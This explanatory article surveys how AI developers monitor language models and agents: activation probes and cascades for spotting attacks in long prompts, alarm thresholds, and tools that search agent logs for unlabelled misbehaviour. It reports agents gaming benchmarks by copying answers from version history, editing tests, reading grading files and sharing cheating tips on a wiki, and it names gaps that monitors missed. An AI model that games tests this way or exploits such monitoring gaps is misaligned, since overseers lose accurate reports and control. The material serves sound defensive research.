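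An automated search also arrived at designs based on the maximum. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe. The final design missed 4.76 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 1.72 per cent of the long harmless prompts. But the search used some long prompts to decide which designs to keep, so it had more help than the window probe.

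Looking for a local peak is less useful when the text is short or the relevant information is spread through it. On ordinary text-classification tasks, with training and test examples from the same source, the median AUROC was 0.983 for attention and 0.979 for the window probe. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested probes on texts of up to 512 tokens and obtained a mean AUROC of 0.952 from the last token, 0.885 from the maximum and 0.853 from the average. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), on detecting false statements made up by a model, the maximum beat the average by 0.783 to 0.759 on one language model and tied with it on another.

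### The price of taking a maximum

Every extra stretch of text gives a maximum-based probe another chance to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough to raise an alarm. If each of n windows has an independent chance p of exceeding the threshold by mistake, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless prompt is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A prompt of a million tokens contains 100,000 separate ten-token windows. If each window has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in the whole prompt is 9.5 per cent. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which has 100 such windows, the chance is 0.01 per cent. A threshold that causes almost no false alarms on short prompts can therefore cause many on long ones.

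The 20-head maximum probe flagged 1.12 per cent of ordinary short prompts but 82.14 per cent of long harmless ones. A version with fewer heads flagged 7.76 per cent of the long harmless prompts. Results for some maximum-based probes also varied a lot with the random initial weights.

The window probe did much better than the formula predicts. It flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts. If those averaged 1,000 tokens and errors were independent, nearly every million-token prompt would set off an alarm. The actual figure was 1.23 per cent, or 10 prompts out of 812.

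One possible explanation is that the researchers built the long harmless prompts by adding code to coding queries from the short test set. If the false alarms came mostly from the queries, the added code would have made little difference. Ten alarms are too few to tell whether the added code had any effect. The result is encouraging for ordinary code, but it may not hold for other long texts, such as security manuals, in which many passages resemble an attack.

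### How much worse is a missed attack?

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on a separate set of short prompts. The weights were 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for the false negative rate on attacks, and 2 for the false positive rate on harmless security questions that resembled attacks. They reasoned that real attacks are very rare and that ordinary users should almost never be blocked, but that an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable.

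These weights penalize the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the missed-attack rate, but harmless prompts are far more common than attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the weights imply that one missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm.

The team first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which at that base rate would make a miss only 200 times as bad. They raised the weight because the probes were missing too many attacks.

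| Window probe | Weight of 1 on missed attacks | Weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |

The change cut misses on long attacks by more than two thirds but roughly tripled false alarms. A comparison of probes that reports only one kind of error can therefore reflect how the developers weighted the two kinds as much as how good the probes are.

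### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Attacks are so rare that most of a probe's alarms will be false, as with intrusion alarms, so a company may not want to block prompts on the probe's score alone. In a *cascade*, a cheap detector handles the clear cases and passes the others to a more expensive one. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds:

- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as safe.
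- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system treats the prompt as an attack.
- If the score is in between, a language model decides.

When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided about 8 per cent of cases, the cascade had a lower overall error than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The researchers also report that a cascade could beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost.

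Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost of a simpler cascade, in which the second stage examines everything above a single threshold, as

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second stage. They ignore harmful prompts because there are so few. Suppose the probe costs 0.1 per cent as much as the second stage, and 8 per cent of harmless prompts go through. The total is then 8.1 per cent of the cost of using the second stage every time. In their tests on requests about biological weapons, the best cascades cut the cost more than tenfold without performing significantly worse.

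Some cascades did slightly better than the more compute-intensive classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happened because the two stages made different mistakes, so the stage that used less compute removed harmless prompts that the other would have flagged.

But the second stage can't catch an attack that the first stage doesn't pass on. In the million-token example, an averaging probe would give the attack almost the same score as harmless code and treat it as safe, however capable the second-stage language model is. KRONE had the same weakness with intrusions made of familiar log patterns. The first stage therefore needs a way of combining scores that works on long prompts, and a low enough threshold for passing them on.

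*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) makes a low threshold easier to accept. Its first stage sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them, so a false alarm there uses some computing time but does not block the user. This design cut the computing overhead by a factor of 5.4 with similar robustness. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer cascade for the company's internal traffic, which starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

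### Labels for segments instead of whole conversations

The Gemini probes learned from one label per prompt. A single label doesn't identify which part of a text was harmful, and this matters more in a long session where a model refuses one request, helps with several harmless ones and later does something dangerous.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026) labelled the parts of each conversation separately to build a probe for the company's language model Beam. A language model divided about 52,000 training conversations into segments, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation. It then labelled over a million segments as harmful or harmless and left the uncertain ones unlabelled.

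Their probe is a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates it at every token. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers trained pairs of these networks that differed only in whether each segment or each conversation had a label. They measured performance with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates of up to 10 per cent. These are the results for one pair:

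| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful help from the model | Identifying conversations that contain harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| one per segment | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| one per conversation | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

The probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, but it was poor at finding where the harm was. The other two pairs showed the same pattern.

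With thresholds set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless validation conversations, the full probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful segments in the test. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text, caught 72.7 per cent. The gap overstates the probe's advantage, because the probe also flagged more of the harmless segments, 10.8 per cent against 7.2. For whole conversations the two were almost equal, at 94.1 and 92.6 per cent. Kimi K3 is also a general-purpose model, whereas the probe was trained on a million labels for this task. The test left out the segments that the labelling model classed as uncertain, which are probably the hardest.

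The probe still tended to flag harmless segments when the conversation contained harm elsewhere. It flagged 21.0 per cent of them, compared with 0.8 per cent of segments in entirely harmless conversations. Some of these alarms may have been correct, since the researchers reviewed the flagged segments and thought many did contain harmful material. In the 2,828 harmful conversations, the first alarm came during the first harmful segment in 1,586, before it in 279 and after it in 795. The other 168 raised no alarm.

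Long sessions produced far fewer false alarms than the formula for independent windows suggests. The probe flagged 0.56 per cent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens, although none of its training conversations was longer than about 221,000 tokens. A probe with the same kind of attention as the Gemini one, also trained on segment labels, flagged 1.62 per cent. The three language models that read the text flagged at most 0.09 per cent, but they scored each session as a whole rather than deciding at every token.

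### From scores to alarms

A probe can rank dangerous inputs above safe ones most of the time and still be useless as an alarm. In an example from Gao (2026), *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an AI agent attempted each task ten times, and a probe read its activations before an action that might be unsafe. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But when its threshold was set to limit false alarms to 5 per cent of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks that included an unsafe attempt.

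This is possible because a strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring safe cases. If a few of them score above nearly all the unsafe ones, the threshold has to be above them too, so it misses nearly all the unsafe cases even if the remaining cases are ranked well. Gao tested fewer than the planned minimum of 40 unsafe cases and therefore treats the result as insufficiently supported.

Some of the difficulty comes from what counts as one case. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, ten attempts have a chance of

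1 − 0.95^10 = 40.1 per cent

The calculation is the same as for text windows, with attempts in place of windows. Whether ten attempts should count as one case depends on how people use the agent. Gao chose ten as a stress test, and an agent that runs only once would not have this problem.

Gao proposes setting the threshold using whole cases. The developer collects safe cases that were not used in training, takes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the highest of these scores. By the same calculation as for the Shuttle's safe flights, the developer needs at least 59 independent safe cases to be 95 per cent confident that the true false alarm rate is no higher than 5 per cent. With more cases, the developer can use the second-highest score or a lower one. Gao recommends setting no threshold if there are fewer than 59 cases, and warns against counting the resulting absence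 of false alarms as a success.

The guarantee fails if the monitor later encounters a different kind of safe case. For the same agent, Gao used 100 safe cases to set thresholds for a 10 per cent limit, but two other versions of the monitor raised false alarms in 18.7 and 20.0 per cent of safe test cases. Alfano and colleagues found a smaller difference. At the 5 per cent setting, their probe flagged 2.5 per cent of the harmless conversations they had generated and 6.9 per cent of those from real use.

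For a probe that screens long prompts, each safe case would be a complete long prompt, so that its highest score reflects all its windows. A 5 per cent false positive rate is far too high for ordinary users. Limiting it to 0.1 per cent with the same confidence would require no attacks and about 3,000 long harmless prompts, which a company with many users could collect. But harmless prompts can't be used to estimate how many attacks the new threshold would miss, so the company would also have to build long prompts containing harmful requests, as Kramár and colleagues did.

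## Searching the logs of AI agents for misbehaviour nobody has labelled

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to run commands, edit files or search the web. Its log records each call, and a company that runs thousands of agents collects more logs than its staff can read. Almost every entry is harmless. The activation probes for Gemini and Beam learned from labelled examples of harm, but an agent can misbehave in a way that nobody has thought to label.

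SWE-bench tests whether agents can repair known faults in software. Some agents ran git log, which lists a project's saved versions, and copied the official repair from there. Programmers use the command every day. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, which described it as "a routine investigation step". The model recognised the problem only after they explained the trick.

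### How Hodoscope compares groups of agents

Hodoscope is a program that helps a person find such behaviour without a list of things to look for. It relies on the assumption that misbehaviour is more common in some groups of runs than in others. The groups can be different models on the same test, or one model on different kinds of task. It works in five steps:

1. It splits each run into actions. An action is one tool call and its result.
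2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. The summary leaves out the names of files, libraries and projects.
3. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Hodoscope then places the actions as points on a flat map, keeping similar ones close together.
4. It estimates how densely each group fills each part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
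5. It colours the areas where a group is over-represented and suggests an order for reading the actions. A person reads them and decides whether anything is wrong.

With K groups, the difference for group g at point p is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (sum of the other groups' densities at p) / (K − 1)

where f_g is the density of group g. If m of the groups do the same thing with density d and the others never do it, the difference for each of the m groups is

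d × (K − m) / (K − 1)

With 15 groups, a habit found in only one group produces a difference of d, a habit shared by five produces a difference of 0.71d, and a habit shared by all 15 produces no difference.

Hodoscope ranks actions by the product of a weight based on Δ and the distance to the nearest action already on the list, so the reviewer sees varied examples early instead of many copies of the same one.

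The raw text of an action is full of details about the project, so without the summaries, actions can cluster by project instead of by purpose, much as a large background feature dominated the distances in the nearest-neighbour rule. When Zhong and colleagues left the summaries out of their SWE-bench test, the first misbehaving action fell from about 3rd place on the list to 31st.

### The answers left in Commit0

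Commit0 tests agents by having them rewrite working code that has been removed from software libraries. Zhong and colleagues compared the runs of 15 models and noticed a cluster of actions distinctive of one, MiniMax-M2.5. The model was finding the original code in the libraries' version history and copying it. Nobody had reported this flaw in the test. After Zhong and colleagues told the maintainers, the old versions were removed from the test and five models' scores fell.

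| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

These scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell by five tasks and each of the other models' scores fell by two. Chance could explain a drop of two for any single model, but it is unlikely to explain the drop of five for MiniMax-M2.5, the model that Hodoscope had singled out.

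The researchers also used Hodoscope to rediscover two known problems. One was the git log trick, which a model called iQuest-Coder used in SWE-bench runs. The other was cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests. In all three cases they measured how far down the list the first clear example appeared.

| Test | Share of actions that clearly misbehaved | Hodoscope | Densest areas first, no comparison of groups | Random order |
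|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1st | 1st | 6th |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3rd | 4th | 29th |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4th | 62nd | 91st |

Hodoscope reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with uniform random sampling. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two tests, a reviewer who started with the most crowded parts of the map would have done almost as well.

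These figures probably overstate how well the method works. People who knew the answer wrote the pattern-matching rule used to identify the first example. A reviewer unfamiliar with the git log trick might read that action and move on, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. The positions also apply only within a group that the researchers had already picked out. Someone checking all 15 models would have to read the top of 15 lists. Zhong and Raghunathan had also helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looked like. Commit0 is the strongest evidence because the problem was new. Each of the three investigations took the researchers less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions.

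The method is also cheap. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, and replacing the language models with ones from 2024 hardly changed the results.

### A profile of normal tool use

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) takes an approach closer to DeepLog's. It learns from past runs how an agent normally uses its tools, then flags departures from that pattern. It needs only the order of the tool calls and their inputs and outputs, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record.

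One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the symptoms, asks for a recommendation, then fetches a checklist from each recommended department. TraceAegis builds its profile from such runs in three steps:

1. It arranges the tools in levels according to the order in which past runs used them.
2. It splits each run into units that pass once through the levels, such as symptoms, recommendation, orthopaedics.
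3. A language model turns units with the same calls into a rule, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains a unit whose order of calls is not in the profile. If the order is in the profile, a language model checks whether the content fits the rule. TraceAegis therefore also flags a run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

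Splitting runs into units reduces false alarms. If a patient needs two departments that no past patient needed together, the run can still pass because each unit is familiar. For the same reason, TraceAegis can miss harm that comes only from combining units.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the clinic agent and on one that submits purchase requests. They generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs had calls in a new order, and the other half had a familiar order but the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

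| Agent | Detector | New order, caught | Familiar order, caught | All abnormal runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 141 of 150 | 148 of 150 | 96% |
| Purchasing | TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 | 93% |
| Purchasing | TraceAegis with Gemma 3 27B | 150 of 150 | 64 of 150 | 71% |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 143 of 150 | 84 of 150 | 76% |

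The published precision and accuracy imply that the tests included about 300 normal runs for each agent, and that TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged about 10 of the clinic agent's (3 per cent) and 21 of the purchasing agent's (7 per cent). If one clinic run in 10,000 were abnormal, only about one alarm in 350 would be real.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. Testers planted 140 abnormal sequences, including some in which the agent wrote its report before checking its findings, and TraceAegis caught 132. The researchers give no false alarm rate for this trial.

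The method assumes that the agent has a stable workflow and that the past runs were normal. A coding agent can solve the same problem in many ways, so its profile would either be very large or cause many false alarms. Bad runs in the training logs are a more serious problem, because new logs can add relationships between tools to the profile but never remove any. The language model that writes the rules drops conditions that appear in only a few runs, which would help against a single bad run but not against misbehaviour repeated across many runs.

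### What each method misses

Suppose that agents copy answers from version history, and that nobody has yet realised this is cheating.

| Who copies | Comparison of groups | Profile of past runs |
|---|---|---|
| one model, and no past run did | a visible cluster | flagged |
| every model, but no past run did | little or no difference | flagged |
| one model, and past runs did too | a visible cluster | accepted |
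| every model, and past runs did too | little or no difference | accepted |
| one run, once, and no past run did | too few points for a cluster | flagged |

Each method therefore catches some misbehaviour that the other misses, but both fail when the habit is old and universal. A developer can sometimes solve this by finding a better comparison, such as an older model or a version of the task without the loophole.

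Both also depend on what the log contains. If an agent runs a script that reads private keys and uploads them, its log may show only one harmless-looking command. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead records the agent's activity from the operating system, including every program it starts, file it opens and computer it contacts. Using fixed rules for forbidden actions, it detected planted attacks in four of five categories and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. By the calculation used for the Shuttle's safe flights, 50 clean runs are consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 6 per cent.

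### What a clean log can support

Suppose a company's agents have updated documentation 10,000 times and the log records no harm. A monitor fitted to that log can provide evidence that a new run resembles the old ones. If the old runs really were harmless, the company can also use them to estimate the monitor's false positive rate on documentation tasks, but not its false negative rate.

The log does say something about how common harm is, but only in combination with a number that it does not contain. Let p be the share of runs that are harmful, and s the chance that someone would have noticed and recorded a harmful one. Each run then has a chance p × s of producing a record of harm. By the rule of three, n runs without such a record give an upper bound of

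p ≤ 3 / (n × s)

| Chance that someone would have recorded the harm | Upper bound on harmful runs after 10,000 clean ones |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 0 | none |

For a kind of harm nobody has thought of, s may be close to zero. Before Zhong and colleagues looked at Commit0, more clean records from it would have provided almost no evidence that agents were not copying answers.

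The worst outcomes have no recorded cases, even in other types of task. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered estimating the probability that an AI developer loses control of its own coding agents. They rejected that approach partly because no catastrophic case has ever happened, and instead examined how the safeguards fit together.

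### Planting incidents in tasks that look safe

A company can estimate s by planting harmful actions in ordinary runs and counting how many its monitor and reviewers catch, as airports do by adding images of weapons to baggage scans. The planted actions should cover every type of task, including those with a clean record. If the monitor catches all k actions planted in one type of task, the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on its detection rate for that type is 0.05^(1/k). The bound is 74 per cent for 10 actions, 86 per cent for 20 and 95 per cent for 59.

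If the company planted 20 incidents in documentation tasks and caught them all, it could take s to be at least 86 per cent. The bound on harmful runs would then be about 0.035 per cent. Confidence in that figure would be somewhat less than 95 per cent, because either of the two bounds might be wrong.

A pooled detection rate can hide a low rate on one kind of case, so the company needs to report each type of task separately. With Gemma, TraceAegis caught 71 per cent of the abnormal purchasing runs. It caught all of those that made calls in a new order, but only 43 per cent of those that made them in a familiar order. In the company trial it caught 94 per cent of the 140 incidents and missed eight. If there had been ten incidents in each of 14 types of task, all eight misses could have been in one type, and it would have caught only 20 per cent of the incidents there.

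Real incidents make more realistic tests than invented ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company recreated internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved and reran them with a new monitor. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor, but it gave no counts. Like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, the test is weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new incidents.

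### Reading unflagged runs at random

Planted incidents cover only harms that the testers thought of. To look for others, reviewers can read a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag. If they read a sample of *a* runs, find no harmful ones, and would recognise a share *r* of harmful runs, the rule of three again gives an upper bound of 3/(*a* × *r*) on the share of unflagged runs that are harmful.

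The sample must include enough runs of each type of task. Suppose reviewers can read 300 runs a week across ten types, one of which makes up 1 per cent of traffic. Sampling in proportion to traffic would include three runs of that type. Even if perfect reviewers found no harm in those three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of that type's runs that are harmful would be 63 per cent. Splitting the sample equally would include 30 runs of the type, and if all 30 were clean, the bound would fall to 9.5 per cent.

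Reading logs at random is better at revealing common habits that nobody has recognised as a problem than at finding rare catastrophes. On ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues' random order reached the first cheating action after about 91 actions. If only one action in 10,000 had been cheating, it would have taken about 10,000.

Agents can misbehave in runs that pass every test, and a monitor that relies on test results would not flag those runs. Bühler and colleagues gave agents 77 tasks, ran each task three times with each model, and examined the cases where all three runs passed every test. In 18 per cent of these cases the agent had done things unrelated to the task, and in 7 per cent it had read the files used for grading.

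Audits may also keep reviewers familiar with ordinary behaviour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that people who see only rare anomalies may lose that familiarity. But a random sample consists almost entirely of harmless runs, so the low-prevalence effect will make reviewers less likely to notice a harmful one. Mixing planted incidents into the sample would counteract this and provide an estimate of r.

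### A general language model as a second reader

A language model can read far more runs than people can, and it doesn't have to learn what is normal from the company's own logs. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used models to search ChatGPT conversations without a list of failures to check. The models looked for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and assessed whether ChatGPT had caused it.

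Conversations whose mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT answered an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted all the user's data. The models reading the conversations also found problems that the users seemed not to have noticed. Stronger models did better, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1, so current models may do better still.

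The user's mood is modestly useful for choosing which logs to read, because doubling the rate of violations only halves the reading needed to find one. It is of little use when an agent works for hours with no user to react.

The evidence from agent logs is mixed. In 150 purchasing runs where the steps came in a familiar order but had the wrong content, GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 when it judged the runs without help, and 130 when TraceAegis gave it rules drawn from past runs. A general model may need information about what is normal for a task before it can recognise a wrong step. However, if the rules come from contaminated logs, the model using them will repeat their mistakes.

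Showing a model examples of misbehaviour can make it better or worse at detecting misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating, found with Hodoscope, to the instructions of models judging ImpossibleBench runs. The AUROC of GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, rose from 0.619 to 0.684. For the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, it fell from 0.967 to 0.926, and the share of cheating runs caught at a 5 per cent false positive rate fell from 86 to 58 per cent. The researchers suggest that the examples narrowed what the stronger model looked for. A company could avoid this by having one model read the logs with examples and another read them without.

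### Alarms and gaps in ordinary use

Few developers publish how often their monitors raise an alarm, but *Wink* (2026) does. Its monitor checked 42,807 runs of coding agents, sampled from real use over five weeks, and detected misbehaviour in 12,499 (29.2 per cent).

| Type of misbehaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
| failed tool calls | 14.02% |
| unrequested changes | 6.62% |
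| loops | 5.21% |

Some runs had more than one problem, so the shares add up to more than the total. No team could investigate alarms on nearly a third of all runs, but Wink responds by sending the agent a reminder, so a false alarm does little harm. The developers had named the four types in advance, so the count doesn't measure how often the agents did something nobody had listed.

OpenAI's experience suggests that ordinary use reveals such behaviour. During limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods, the company saw unwanted actions that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and it paused access. It then added a monitor that examines the whole run, because individually acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI reported no further serious circumvention of its safeguards, but it did not report how many alarms the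 monitor had raised.

A low number of alarms is reassuring only about the activity the monitor covers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, says that the system doesn't cover requests made through one of the company's two main interfaces for text models, and that it covers some other requests but can't stop them automatically. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a similar gap at Anthropic, whose internal monitoring covered only traffic from the coding tool Claude Code and missed calls by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than on research workloads, where the incident arose.

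It is also unclear who would act on an alarm. Carlucci and colleagues combined developers' public documents into a description of one typical company and found no named person or team with the authority to pause or restrict its agents, though outsiders cannot check whether such a person or team exists.

In September 2026, outside researchers discovered that some of OpenAI's agents had been posting on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts. The agents used the site to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the posts, so it is unknown whether its own monitors had flagged them. The company argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish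 a framework for reporting them.

A monitor that compared each site's activity with that site's history could have raised an alarm after a few dozen of the 17,000 posts, because the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The posts might not stand out in a log of all the agents' web traffic.
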